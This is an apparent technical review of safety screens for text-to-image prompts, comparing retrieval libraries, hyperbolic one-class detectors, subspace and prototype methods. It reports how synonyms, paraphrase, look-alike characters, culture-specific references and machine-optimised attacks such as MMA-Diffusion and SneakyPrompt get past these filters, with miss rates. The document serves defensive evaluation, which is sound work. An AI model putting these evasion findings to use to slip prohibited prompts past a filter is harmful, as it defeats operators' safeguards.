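The added examples came from the validation splits of I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion, and the test prompts came from the rest of the same collections. Because the harmful and harmless halves of I2P++ differ in writing style, the model could learn from the added examples which style goes with which label. The harmless half comes from COCO, which has about five captions per photograph, so some captions in the library may describe the same photographs as captions in the test set. The rise to 0.791 shows that the screen adapts quickly to a known source of prompts, but it is weak evidence of how the screen would handle kinds of harm that the library has never covered.

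This result is still useful to operators, who often discover a new type of harmful prompt and need to block it quickly. Chen and colleagues estimate that a library update takes effect within minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

Examples from the wrong source may lower the model's scores. With no examples, the model scored 0.377 on I2P++ and 0.959 on Unsafe Diffusion, both higher than with four examples from the CoPro library. The paper doesn't discuss this or say whether the same model was tested with and without examples, but irrelevant examples could plausibly worsen the predictions of a model trained to rely on them.

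Relevance also seems to matter more than the number of examples retrieved. With the full library, the screen scored 0.795 on ordinary I2P++ prompts using one harmless and one harmful example, 0.791 using two of each and 0.839 using four of each. Most of this screen's benefit came from comparing the prompt with the closest harmless example and the closest harmful one.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model follows its examples. They swapped every label in the CoPro library, removed the explanations and ran the CoPro test prompts again. The verdict changed from safe to unsafe for 99.49% of the harmless prompts, but from unsafe to safe for only 12.29% of the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. The results are consistent with the model answering "unsafe" if either the prompt or a similar example suggests harm.

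An operator can therefore expect a new harmful example to take effect almost every time. Adding a harmless example to correct a false positive is less reliable, because the model may still flag the prompt. Mistakenly labeling an example as harmful can also cause false positives among prompts near it. Disciplined Diffusion's final classifier makes no judgment of the prompt independent of the examples, because its only inputs are two similarity scores.

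### Modelling only the harmless prompts

Harmless prompts are plentiful, while harmful ones vary and change as people look for ways past the screen. A one-class method learns a boundary around harmless prompts alone and treats anything outside it as suspicious. It needs no list of harmful concepts, so in principle it could catch kinds of harm that nobody has recorded.

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a screen called HyPE. Its text encoder places embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. Such a space suits hierarchies because general ideas can sit near the centre and the many specific ones further out.

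An embedding in this space has one special entry, $x_0$, and a list of ordinary entries, $\tilde{x}$. If $\kappa$ sets how strongly the space curves, the distance from the centre is

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\,\operatorname{arccosh}\bigl(\sqrt{\kappa}\,x_0\bigr), \qquad x_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\kappa} + \|\tilde{x}\|^2}$$

HyPE flags the prompt if this distance exceeds a radius $R$. The distance depends on the length of $\tilde{x}$ but not its direction. With $\kappa = 1$, a length of 1 gives a distance of 0.88 and a length of 2 gives 1.44. Cosine similarity, by contrast, ignores length and compares only directions.

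The centre is fixed, so $R$ is the only number HyPE learns. For $n$ harmless training prompts, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}R^2 + \frac{1}{n\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\; d(x_i) - R\bigr)$$

The first term favours a small radius, and the second penalises harmless prompts that fall outside it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the share of training prompts outside the boundary equals $\nu R$. A larger $\nu$ therefore gives a smaller radius and more flagged prompts. The paper's main text describes the effect of $\nu$ the wrong way round, but its appendix agrees with the formula. Maljkovic and colleagues set $\nu$ to 0.0325, so with a radius of 1, for example, 3.25% of the training prompts would fall outside.

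HyPE depends on harmful examples more than the phrase "trained only on benign prompts" suggests. Its encoder comes from *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) and was trained on pairs of harmless and harmful captions with their pictures. The training placed harmless captions closest to the centre, followed by harmless pictures, harmful captions and harmful pictures. Distance from the centre is therefore already a measure of harm before HyPE learns its radius. Maljkovic and colleagues also used harmful prompts to choose $\nu$, picking the value with the best balance of detection and precision on a mixed validation set.

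A comparison with ordinary CLIP embeddings suggests that a boundary around harmless prompts works only if the encoder has been trained to move harmful prompts outside it. Maljkovic and colleagues fitted a similar boundary in CLIP's space, without that training, and report a precision of 0.08, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 score (which combines the two) of 0.66. These figures are inconsistent, since a precision of 0.08 would give an F1 score of about 0.15. A precision of 0.50 would fit the other two figures, but the check would still have performed badly, because on a balanced test it would have flagged nearly every prompt, harmful or not.

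The encoder's training covered about 20 categories of harm, including violence, nudity, drug use and theft. Nothing in its training would push other prohibited content, such as a company's logo, away from the centre. HyPE can therefore catch unrecorded kinds of harm only if they resemble these categories.

On ordinary prompts, HyPE correctly classified 99% of the harmful prompts in NSFW-56k and 99% of 30,000 harmless COCO captions. It caught only 66% of a 340-prompt subset of I2P that Maljkovic and colleagues selected for strongly sexual or violent content. Latent Guard, the pairwise check, correctly classified 52%, 84% and 35% of the same three sets.

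The COCO result is less impressive than it looks. HyPE learned its radius from harmless captions in ViSU, a collection that Poppi, Poppi and colleagues built from COCO captions for *Safe-CLIP* (2023). The test captions therefore come from the same source as the training captions, and some may be identical. A language model produced the harmful half of ViSU by inserting harmful content into the same captions. This may explain the weaker result on I2P, whose prompts come from real users and often express harm less directly.

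Whether unusual harmless prompts fall outside the boundary is the main question for any one-class method. Maljkovic and colleagues don't report false positive rates for their paired test sets, but one can calculate them from the published precision and recall. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts,

$$\text{false positive rate} = \text{recall} \times \left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1\right)$$

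| Test set | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ViSU in English | 98% | 2% |
| MMA-Diffusion's target prompts and harmless rewrites | 92% | 2% |
| SneakyPrompt's source prompts and harmless rewrites | 93% | 44% |
| ViSU in Italian | 84% | 24% |
| ViSU in French | 87% | 29% |
| ViSU in Spanish | 90% | 33% |

Translating captions raised the false positive rate from 2% to between 24% and 33%, even though it left their meaning largely unchanged. The encoder was trained on English, so captions in other languages were unlike its training data, and many ended up far from the centre. HyPE flags unfamiliar prompts as well as harmful ones, and its score doesn't distinguish between the two.

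The two sets of rewrites show that benign prompts close to a harmful concept can also cause false positives. Maljkovic and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to turn each harmful prompt into a harmless counterpart and checked the results by hand. One example from the SneakyPrompt set still has a woman in red lingerie, now dancing with a man. In an example from the MMA-Diffusion set, a woman gives her husband a present, which is unrelated to the original subject. Such differences may explain why the false positive rate was 44% on the SneakyPrompt set and 2% on the MMA-Diffusion set. Even allowing for the SneakyPrompt set's small size of 182 pairs, 44% is far too high for a screen that blocks prompts outright.

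Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with images. When they used distance from the centre to classify images from several sources, they wrongly flagged 16.5% of the harmless ones, compared with at most 8.3% for five other classifiers. Their threshold differed from HyPE's, so the figure doesn't apply to prompts, but it suggests that the encoder handles harmless material from outside its training data poorly.

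A one-class screen can correct these errors by training on more varied harmless prompts, but it has only one radius, so moving the boundary outwards to accept Spanish captions also lets through any harmful prompt at the same distance from the centre. A library of individual examples can accept the Spanish captions by storing some of them, without changing how it treats prompts elsewhere in the space.

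### Summarising a concept with a subspace

*PurifyGen* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2025) compares each token of a prompt with two lists of concepts, one toxic and one clean. It treats each list as a subspace, which is the set of all points that can be reached by scaling and adding the embeddings on the list. One embedding defines a line through the origin, two usually define a plane, and longer lists define higher-dimensional subspaces.

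The distance from a token to a subspace is the length of whatever part of the token's embedding the subspace can't reproduce. If $C$ is a matrix with the toxic embeddings as its columns, and none of them is redundant, then

$$P_C = C\,(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top, \qquad d_C(p) = \|(I - P_C)\,p\|$$

Here $P_C$ maps the token's embedding $p$ to the nearest point in the toxic subspace, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an embedding unchanged. The clean matrix $R$ gives $d_R(p)$ in the same way. The published formula subtracts $C$ itself from $I$. This is impossible unless the two matrices have the same shape, so $C$ has to stand for the projection $P_C$. PurifyGen marks the token as risky if

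$$d_C(p) \le d_R(p)$$

Suppose again that the first two entries of an embedding describe scenery and the third describes violence. Let the toxic subspace be the line through (0, 0, 1) and the clean one the line through (1, 0, 0). A token at (0.3, 0.2, 0.9) is 0.36 from the toxic line and 0.92 from the clean one, so PurifyGen marks it as risky.

Comparing tokens individually avoids the dilution that weakens comparisons of whole prompts, because extra scenery can't hide a risky token. However, innocent words can be harmful in combination, as in Maljkovic and colleagues' example of a bird eating a head. A token's embedding in CLIP reflects the words before it, but it isn't guaranteed to capture the combination.

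The rule also has no threshold for tokens unrelated to both lists. A token at (0.10, 0.99, 0.11) is 0.995 from the toxic line and 0.996 from the clean one, so the rule marks it as risky even though it has almost nothing to do with violence. Cao and colleagues reject plain cosine similarity partly because an embedding can be close to both kinds of concept or to neither. Comparing two distances doesn't solve that problem. Requiring a minimum margin between them would help, but it adds another threshold to choose.

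A subspace summarises a concept well if its examples vary along only a few directions. Adding an example can never increase a token's distance to the subspace, so a longer toxic list makes more tokens look toxic unless the clean list grows with it. The harmful terms that Park and colleagues studied varied along many directions, so a subspace covering all of them would also cover much unrelated text. It would include the opposite of every term and every mixture of terms, because a line through the origin extends both ways and a plane contains everything between two lines.

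PurifyGen uses the token labels to edit the prompt. It replaces each risky token's embedding with one that has less of the toxic content and more of the clean content, then runs the generator. The paper also mentions blocking unsafe prompts, but gives no rule for deciding which prompts to block and which to edit.

Cao and colleagues tested the token rule only indirectly, by comparing edits made with and without it. With the rule, the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell collection was 12.6%, compared with 28.5% without it, and pictures from harmless captions matched their text slightly better. These results support editing selectively, but the experiment measured finished pictures, so the share of harmless prompts that contain at least one "risky" token remains unknown. A screen that blocked every such prompt could have a high false positive rate, because the rule has 20 chances to make a mistake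 on a 20-token prompt.

### Several prototypes for one concept

A single average is the simplest summary of a concept, but it can misrepresent a broad one. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, point out that violence includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which look very different. They found that existing methods for removing violence from pictures mainly removed bloodshed.

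An average fails here because it can be far from every form of the concept. If a concept has $m$ equally common forms whose embeddings are unrelated, the average has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{m}$ to each, which is 0.58 for three forms and 0.25 for 16. A screen that compared prompts with this average would need a threshold so low that many harmless prompts would exceed it too.

Cai and colleagues instead represent each concept by several prototypes, which are points typical of its different forms. They wrote 400 prompts per concept, each with a counterpart that keeps the scene but omits the concept, and generated four pictures from every prompt. They then subtracted the CLIP embeddings of the counterparts' pictures from those of the originals, which gave 6,400 differences per concept. The subtraction cancels most of the shared scene and leaves what the concept contributes. They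 grouped the differences with k-means and used the cluster centres as prototypes, with 16 for each broad harmful concept, two for a cartoon character and one for an artist's style. Finally, they found text embeddings that point in the same direction as these image prototypes.

The method removes concepts from pictures and does not screen prompts. The generator finds the prototype most similar to the prompt and, if the similarity exceeds a threshold, steers the picture away from that prototype. On I2P, the share of pictures that an automatic detector rated inappropriate fell from 35.6% to 5.2%. These figures measure the combined effect of choosing a prototype and steering, so they do not give a detection rate or a false positive rate for prompts.

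Cai and colleagues varied the number of prototypes from 1 to 128. Up to 16, adding prototypes removed more sexual content but made the pictures match their prompts less closely. With 32 or more, the match largely recovered and removal stayed competitive. The test supports using more than one prototype for a broad concept, but it doesn't establish that 16 is the right number, especially since its prompts came from the same collection used for the main results.

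A filter that compares a prompt's highest similarity to any prototype with a threshold is still a pairwise check, though with a better list of concepts. To make it set-level, a builder would add harmless prototypes and compare the prompt's similarity to the harmful and harmless sets. This would need far less storage than a full library, but it would miss harmful prompts too rare to form their own cluster.

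### Building and maintaining a library

A builder should collect harmless examples from the service's own users where privacy rules allow it, covering all the languages and styles they write in. HyPE's results on translated captions show what can happen without that coverage. Plain photo captions rarely come near a prohibited subject, so the library also needs harmless prompts that do, such as ones about medicine, combat sports and art history.

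Clustering is a sensible way to thin out a large collection, but builders should check what it discards. When Chen and colleagues built their additional library, they formed 1,000 clusters of harmful prompts and dropped any with only one member, which left 700 harmful examples. Some of the 300 discarded prompts may have been mislabelled, but others may have been the only examples of a rare kind of harm. It's safer to have a person review isolated harmful prompts and write a few variants of those that are correctly labelled, so that a check that averages over several neighbours can recognise them.

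Test prompts and the prompts used to set the threshold must both stay separate from the library, and all captions of the same photograph should be on the same side of the split. An additional test set from a source not used in the library gives a better idea of how the screen handles unfamiliar prompts.

Labels should follow a written policy, and each entry should record the reason for its label. Class-RAG's training data shows the effect of inconsistent labels. It contains two nearly identical descriptions of a surgeon skilfully using a scalpel, one labelled harmful for supposedly encouraging self-harm and the other labelled harmless. A third surgical scene is also labelled harmful, and the reasoning written for it cites the harmful example. An operator can find such conflicts by searching for very similar entries with opposite labels and having a person decide which label is right. Some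 of these pairs will be correctly labelled, because one word can make a prompt harmful, and those pairs are among the most valuable entries in the library.

Entries can also differ in how strongly they indicate harm. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 40,000 cases for moderating posts on the social network RedNote. The researchers set a similarity threshold for each case by weighing the violating posts it would catch against the safe posts it would wrongly flag. A case with only indirect signs of harm gets a high threshold, so it affects the verdict only on very similar posts. The same idea would suit image prompts, but an entry's threshold is reliable only if enough validation prompts are similar to that entry.

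When a post matches no case closely enough, Lu and colleagues send it to a human reviewer. Users of an image generator won't wait for a reviewer, so an operator could generate the picture and check it before showing it. *LiSA* (2026), which adapts a general safety filter using reports of its mistakes, uses the original filter's decision when no stored rule applies. Both approaches avoid judging a prompt by examples that have little to do with it.

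When the screen makes a mistake, adding another example isn't always the right response. *Membrane* (2026), a memory of safe and unsafe cases for protecting AI agents, uses a language model to choose among four actions:

- create an entry if nothing in the memory covers this kind of case;
- update an existing entry if it covers the case but could be more precise;
- delete an entry if it misled the screen;
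- skip the case if an existing entry already covers it well enough.

The choice of examples depends mainly on what the memory already covers, which keeps it from filling up with near-copies. For an image generator, a person should approve deletions and any change of label from harmful to harmless, because some users will report a correct refusal as a mistake.

User reports are also a biased source of examples. People complain when the screen blocks a harmless prompt, but someone who gets a prohibited image past the screen has no reason to report it. An operator who updates the library only from complaints will gradually make the screen more permissive. Checking finished images, including a random sample from prompts that passed, can supply the missing examples of harm.

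A policy change may require only new labels. Lu and colleagues tested this, without changing their models, on 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which received a different label under a revised policy. The approach works because their system counts the labels of similar cases, and its models were never trained on the policy. Disciplined Diffusion's projection network and classifier were both trained on the old labels, so a large policy change would require retraining them. Class-RAG's label-flip test suggests that newly permitting something would be harder than newly prohibiting it.

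An audit should check individual entries as well as the screen's overall error rates. The operator can record which entries the screen retrieved for each decision and review those that often appear in decisions that people later reverse. Another easy check is to classify each entry using only the others, because a result that disagrees with the stored label points to either a mistake or an isolated example. Automatically written fields need checking too. One harmful example in Class-RAG's library describes an old man telling stories of his youth, and its explanation field contains the error message "fail to query metagen" instead of a reason.

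After every batch of changes, the operator should rerun the whole test set and compare the detection and false positive rates with those of the previous version. An entry that fixes one complaint can change the verdict on many nearby prompts. Keeping dated copies of the library lets the operator undo a bad update quickly.

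## Testing with synonyms, paraphrase and disguised words

People can ask for a prohibited picture without naming it, and even people who aren't trying to evade a screen use words its builder never listed. A good score on plainly worded prompts therefore doesn't show that a screen will work in practice. Tests on reworded prompts are better evidence, but a screen that handles one kind of rewording well can fail almost completely on another.

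### Five kinds of change

- A synonym replaces a listed word and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. An embedding check can catch it if the encoder gives the two words similar embeddings.
- A paraphrase conveys the same scene without any listed word, often through description or metaphor. No single word carries the harm, so the check depends on how well the encoder represents the whole sentence.
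- Altered spelling includes typing errors, stray punctuation, split or merged words and look-alike characters. A person can still read the text, but the encoder may divide it into different tokens and produce a different embedding.
- Machine-optimised text comes from a program that searches for wording that passes a filter and still steers the generator. It often looks like nonsense to a person, even though its embedding resembles that of a harmful prompt.
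- An indirect or culture-specific reference describes a scene that looks ordinary but has a harmful meaning for people with the right background knowledge. The wording can be perfectly clear. The screen fails if nothing in its encoder or its examples connects the scene with the harm.

Published collections often mix blunt and indirect prompts. I2P, for example, contains both, so you can't tell from a single score on it which kind a screen misses.

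### Synonyms for listed concepts

Liu and colleagues ran a controlled test of synonyms when they introduced Latent Guard in 2024. They started with harmful prompts about the 578 concepts used in training. They made one altered set by having a language model replace each concept with a synonym, and another by replacing the concept with machine-optimised text. The table gives the accuracy of four methods.

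| Method | Explicit | Synonym | Machine-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.587 |
| Raw CLIP similarity | 0.628 | 0.557 | 0.504 |
| Language model | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.867 |
| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.829 |

Half the prompts in each set are harmless, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The harmless half is the same in all three sets, and each method used the same threshold for all of them. Each method's false positive rate is therefore the same in every column, and a change in its accuracy is half the change in its detection rate. Synonyms lowered the detection rate by 51 percentage points for the word list, 14 for raw CLIP similarity and 8 for Latent Guard.

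Raw CLIP similarity performed poorly even on explicit prompts, where its detection rate was only 26 points higher than its false positive rate. On machine-optimised text, the gap was 1 point. These results are weak evidence against pairwise checks in general, because Latent Guard also makes pairwise comparisons but does so in a space trained for the purpose.

The language model, a 7-billion-parameter model that is now long out of date, had a detection rate 24 percentage points higher on machine-optimised prompts than on explicit ones. It may have treated garbled text as suspicious. Liu and colleagues altered only the harmful prompts, so a method could score higher by flagging any odd text. Including garbled harmless prompts would have shown whether a method was doing this.

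Latent Guard did almost as well on 145 concepts that were not in its training data, with accuracies of 0.867, 0.824 and 0.819, but Liu and colleagues had added the names of these concepts to its list for the test. The result shows that an operator can add a concept by name without retraining, but it doesn't show that the check catches unlisted harms. Another of their experiments suggests that it often misses them. When they removed half the concepts from the list, accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.600 on Unsafe Diffusion and from 0.701 to 0.629 on I2P++.

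Even with the full list, those two scores fall further below 0.868 than the synonym score does, although Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each collection. Changing the source of the prompts is evidently a harder test than swapping one word in a prompt from a familiar source.

Liu and colleagues also retrained Latent Guard without the harmless versions of its training sentences. Its AUC fell only from 0.985 to 0.922 on explicit prompts, but it fell from 0.914 to 0.607 on synonyms and from 0.908 to 0.587 on machine-optimised text. Harmless examples therefore account for most of Latent Guard's resistance to rewording, even though it doesn't use them when screening prompts. This supports using harmless examples, but doesn't show whether a screen also needs to store them and compare each new prompt with them.

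Weighting words by relevance helped mainly with machine-optimised text. Removing the weighting lowered the AUC on that text from 0.908 to 0.818 but barely changed the AUC on synonyms.

### Altered spelling

Class-RAG retrieves labelled examples for a language model to read. Chen and colleagues also trained the same language model without retrieval, which allows a more direct test of the effect of stored examples. They applied eight spelling and formatting changes to the whole CoPro test set, including the harmless prompts, so a screen could not score well just by flagging strange text.

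The average AUPRC was 0.938 with retrieval and 0.908 without it. Both averages include the unaltered prompts, on which both versions scored 1.000. For the eight changes alone, the averages were 0.930 with retrieval and 0.896 without it.

Changes of case, added punctuation and added spaces had almost no effect on either version, with every score at 0.999 or above. The other five did:

| Change | Training concepts, no retrieval | Training concepts, retrieval | New concepts, no retrieval | New concepts, retrieval |
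|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | 0.877 | 0.920 | 0.886 | 0.889 |
| Merged words | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.697 | 0.805 | 0.709 | 0.780 |
| Typing errors | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.825 | 0.839 |
| Split words | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.874 |

On the training concepts, retrieval helped with all five changes and helped most with look-alike characters. On new concepts, it still helped with look-alike characters but worsened results for merged and split words. Averaged over all eight changes, its advantage shrank from 0.034 to 0.006. The library came from the training concepts, so the harmful examples retrieved for a new concept were probably about something else.

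The benefit also depends on the embedding model that finds the examples, because a library is of little use if a few changed characters lead the search to the wrong entries. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with embeddings from WPIE, a small moderation model, instead of DRAGON RoBERTa. The average including unaltered prompts was then 0.912 on training concepts, barely above the language model's 0.908 without retrieval. On new concepts it was 0.901, below the 0.915 without retrieval.

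WPIE can also classify prompts by itself, and its pattern of failure was quite different. Added punctuation reduced its score on training concepts from 0.981 to 0.563, close to guessing, but its 0.980 on inserted text was the best of any method. An average over eight changes hides these differences and depends on which changes the tester included. Dropping the three easy changes would lower Class-RAG's average on training concepts to 0.888.

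### Paraphrase and machine-optimised text

Machine-optimised text can be easier than a paraphrase for a meaning-based screen to catch, even though it looks more alarming. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* compares five filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A word list and a text classifier check only the prompt, two other filters check the picture, and the fifth combines all four. The paper measures the share of prompts that lead to at least one risky picture in two attempts.

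On plainly worded prompts, this share was 79% with no filter, 17% with the text classifier and 12% with the word list. The word list had an advantage because the researchers wrote it for the benchmark's categories and had a language model polish the prompts to make their risky content clearer.

Machine-optimised prompts from the MMA-Diffusion attack got past the word list in many categories, but were less effective against the text classifier than any of the four other attacks. Metaphorical rewordings written by language models were much better at getting past the classifier. The benchmark presents these results in a chart without numerical values, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

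The explanation in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* is that machine-optimised text drops the listed words but keeps the harmful meaning in its embedding. Without that meaning, the generator wouldn't draw the intended picture. A metaphor can shift the embedding, and the generator or the viewer then supplies the rest of the meaning.

*SafeGuider* supports the same conclusion. Its classifier uses CLIP's summary embedding, and the paper measured the distance between groups of prompts in that space. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, machine-optimised prompts scored 0.993 against harmless ones, and prompts with substituted vocabulary scored 0.496. The table shows the percentage of sexual prompts that four text screens missed. I2P and SneakyPrompt represent substituted vocabulary, and Ring-A-Bell and P4D machine-optimised text.

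| Screen | I2P | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuider's classifier | 5.48% | 2.78% | 0.01% | 0.46% |
| GuardT2I | 25.46% | 6.50% | 0.82% | 11.01% |
| Off-the-shelf text classifier | 25.00% | 6.67% | 1.65% | 14.68% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 91.00% | 33.00% | 25.93% | 70.18% |

I2P was the hardest collection for all four screens, although many of its prompts rarely produce prohibited pictures.

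The lower miss rates of GuardT2I and the off-the-shelf classifier also came with many false positives. They blocked 48% and 35% of COCO captions, compared with 0.15% for SafeGuider's classifier and 1% for OpenAI's service. SafeGuider achieves its low miss rates without blocking everything, although plain captions are an easy test of false positives.

These results are weaker evidence of how well the classifier handles unfamiliar rewordings. SafeGuider trained it on about 80% of a collection that included 8,585 prompts with substituted vocabulary and 2,000 machine-optimised ones. The classifier was therefore trained on both kinds of change, although the four collections in the table were new to it. An experiment that left all machine-optimised text out of training would show whether the classifier had learned to recognise harm or just the disguises in its training data.

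The smallest percentages also look more precise than the data allow. The text screens' results on P4D all fit a set of 218 prompts, so 0.46% would be a single miss, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%. The Ring-A-Bell results fit 243 prompts, so 0.01% must mean no misses, and the true rate could still be about 1.2%.

Maljkovic and colleagues found a similar contrast with HyPE, the screen that models only harmless prompts. They ran MMA-Diffusion against HyPE's own encoder, and HyPE flagged 93% of the resulting prompts, compared with 92% of the originals. When they replaced sensitive words in ViSU captions until a word filter no longer flagged the captions, HyPE's detection rate fell from 98% to 67%.

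Latent Guard followed the same pattern in their tests. It flagged 81% of the original MMA-Diffusion prompts and 80% of the optimised ones, but its detection rate on ViSU fell from 52% to 18%, a far larger drop than the 8 points it lost in its own synonym test. Slightly more than half of the prompts it flagged in the altered ViSU set were harmless. HyPE had an advantage on ViSU because its encoder and radius come from that collection's training data, but both screens lost roughly the same number of points when the words changed.

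GuardT2I, by contrast, flagged 92% of the original MMA-Diffusion prompts but only 10% of the optimised ones. In the *SafeGuider* tests, it caught 82% of a set of prompts from the same attack. The 10% and 82% results probably differ because Maljkovic and colleagues optimised their prompts for HyPE's encoder, while the published set targets ordinary CLIP. Papers can use different prompts under the same attack name, so their scores, including those for Disciplined Diffusion, may not be comparable.

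None of these tests took the screen's decision rule into account. Maljkovic and colleagues also ran one that did, using 1,000 prompts from ViSU and full knowledge of HyPE's decision boundary. They varied how strongly the test favoured avoiding detection over keeping each prompt's original meaning.

| Weight on avoiding detection | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 80% |
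| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 1 | 12% |

Maljkovic and colleagues argue that HyPE remains reliable because the prompts it misses have lost much of their harmful meaning. The example prompts and pictures they offer as support do become milder as the weight increases. The argument is plausible at the bottom of the table, but the middle rows matter more. HyPE would have a serious weakness if many of the prompts it missed at weights of 0.3 or 0.5 still produced prohibited pictures, and a few examples aren't enough to show whether they did.

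*SafeGuider* offers a better measure for such tests. It multiplies the share of prompts that pass the screen by the share of passing prompts that produce a harmful picture, so a prompt that passes only because it has become harmless doesn't count against the screen.

### Meaning that the encoder may not hold

A text encoder can miss the harm in a clearly worded prompt if it lacks local knowledge, such as that a friendly gesture in one country is an insult in another. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts that require such knowledge. Each describes an everyday scene with a documented harmful meaning in one of six world regions, and a native speaker from that region confirmed that the prompt was harmful there. Another 2,648 control prompts are openly harmful and require no local knowledge.

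On a subset of the collection, the prompt filter shared by five image generators passed 98.9% of the culture-specific prompts and 92.1% of the openly harmful controls. All these prompts are harmful, so both figures are miss rates. The published percentages fit subsets of 180 and 140 prompts, so the filter probably blocked 2 culture-specific prompts and 11 controls. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the filter also missed most of the controls, so a lack of cultural knowledge is not its main problem.

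The same caution applies to Jang and colleagues' comparison with machine-optimised attacks. Culture-specific prompts got past both the prompt filter and the picture filter 96.3% of the time, while published attacks did so between 0.6% and 55.2% of the time. But the undisguised controls also got past both filters about 88% of the time. Most of the gap between 55.2% and 96.3% must therefore come from the filters or the choice of prompts.

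Llama Guard 4, a stronger moderation model that Meta designed for conversations with chatbots, gave a different result, blocking 54.4% of the culture-specific prompts and 50.5% of the controls. Its lowest rate was 37.1%, for culture-specific religious offences, where the harm often lies entirely in a symbol. Jang and colleagues base their argument on this variation between subjects, but the overall figures are not evidence that culture-specific prompts are harder for Llama Guard to catch.

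Their best evidence comes from language models acting as judges. One model scored each prompt from 0 to 10 for a named kind of harm, with or without a paragraph of background on the relevant region. The background raised the average score of culture-specific prompts from 6.92 to 7.74 and left that of the controls unchanged. For East Asian prompts, the score was 7.67 with East Asian background, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with European background. Irrelevant background was therefore worse than none, much as Class-RAG did worse with examples from the wrong source than with no examples.

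A reference library could supply some of this knowledge. If an operator stores several scenes that use a particular symbol, a new scene with the same symbol might retrieve them. This works only if the encoder represents the symbol strongly enough to affect which entries are nearest. Otherwise, a family dinner that includes the symbol will mostly retrieve ordinary family dinners.

Labels can also differ by region, because the same scene can be harmful in one and innocent in another. A single library would have to hold the same prompt with both labels or apply one region's standard everywhere. Separate libraries for different markets would avoid this, and Chen and colleagues point out that they cost less to maintain than separate models. The prompts in *CuRSE-Bench* are all in English, so a service would also have to test the languages its users write in.

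### A procedure for testing rewording

A test of rewording should change only the wording. A builder can come close to this with the following steps:

1. Collect harmful prompts, label each with its concept, and add harmless prompts, including some on neighbouring subjects.
2. Set some concepts aside completely. Keep every prompt about them out of the training data, the reference library and the set used to choose the threshold.
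3. Prepare altered versions of the same original prompts, with a separate set for each kind of change. Alter the harmless prompts too, at least for spelling and paraphrase.
4. Have people check that the altered harmful prompts are still harmful, or generate pictures from them in a controlled setting and check those. Remove the prompts that have lost their meaning.
5. Keep all versions of an original prompt on the same side of the split between library and test.
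6. Train the screen once for each kind of change, leaving that kind out of the training data, and then test it on the missing kind.
7. Use one threshold for the whole test, and report the detection rate and the false positive rate separately for every kind.

If the library contains a prompt and the test contains its paraphrase, the test measures whether the screen recognises a reworded version of a prompt it has stored. This is useful to operators because people resubmit blocked prompts in different words. But recognising a paraphrase of a stored prompt is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar prompt, so it needs its own line in the results.

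A tester can use the concepts set aside in the second step to compare pairwise and set-level checks fairly. The tester can first run both checks without any information about the new concept, then give the pairwise check the concept's name and the set-level check a handful of labelled examples, both harmful and harmless. The improvement in each shows how quickly an operator could respond to a new kind of harm. Latent Guard's published test covers only the case where the name is already on the list.

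Uncertainty depends more on the number of concepts than on the number of prompts. Twenty prompts about the same concept tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than twenty prompts about different concepts. If each concept has $m$ prompts and the results within a concept have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

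independent ones. Take 1,000 harmful prompts on 50 concepts, with a correlation of 0.3. They are worth about 149 independent prompts. If the screen flags 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 6.4 percentage points, while a calculation that ignored the concepts would give 2.5. Many of the differences between published screens are smaller than 6 points.

*CuRSE-Bench* shows how large this effect can be in real data. Its culture-specific prompts come from only 1,452 documented references, with about seven prompts for each. Jang and colleagues tested whether judges with the right regional background gave higher scores than judges with the wrong one. Treating every prompt as independent gave a test statistic of 68. Averaging the prompts that shared a documented reason for harm reduced it to 26.5, although the estimated difference hardly changed. The difference was still clear after this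 correction, but a small advantage for one screen over another might not be.

The tester can use resampling to avoid estimating the correlation. The tester draws concepts at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original, and recalculates the detection rate from all their prompts. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. To compare two screens, the tester calculates the difference between their detection rates in every repetition, using the same concepts for both, because a concept that is hard for one screen is often hard for the other.

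## What the Disciplined Diffusion experiments show

Zhang and colleagues tested Disciplined Diffusion on four collections of sexual prompts and report that it removed nearly all nudity from the pictures. Most of their measurements cover retrieval and editing together, and the few that isolate retrieval contradict one another. The experiments therefore don't settle whether comparing a prompt with sets of examples works better than comparing it with single concepts.

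### The editing stage

When the retrieval stage flags a prompt, the system generates the picture but doesn't show it to the user yet. It averages the embeddings of the retrieved harmful examples, giving the closest ones more weight, and measures how similar the picture is to that average. It then divides the compressed picture into a grid, adds noise to one square at a time and measures the similarity again. If noise in a square lowers the similarity, the square probably shows something harmful. An automatic rule, Otsu's method, splits the squares into the two most distinct groups, and the system blurs the group where noise lowered the similarity more.

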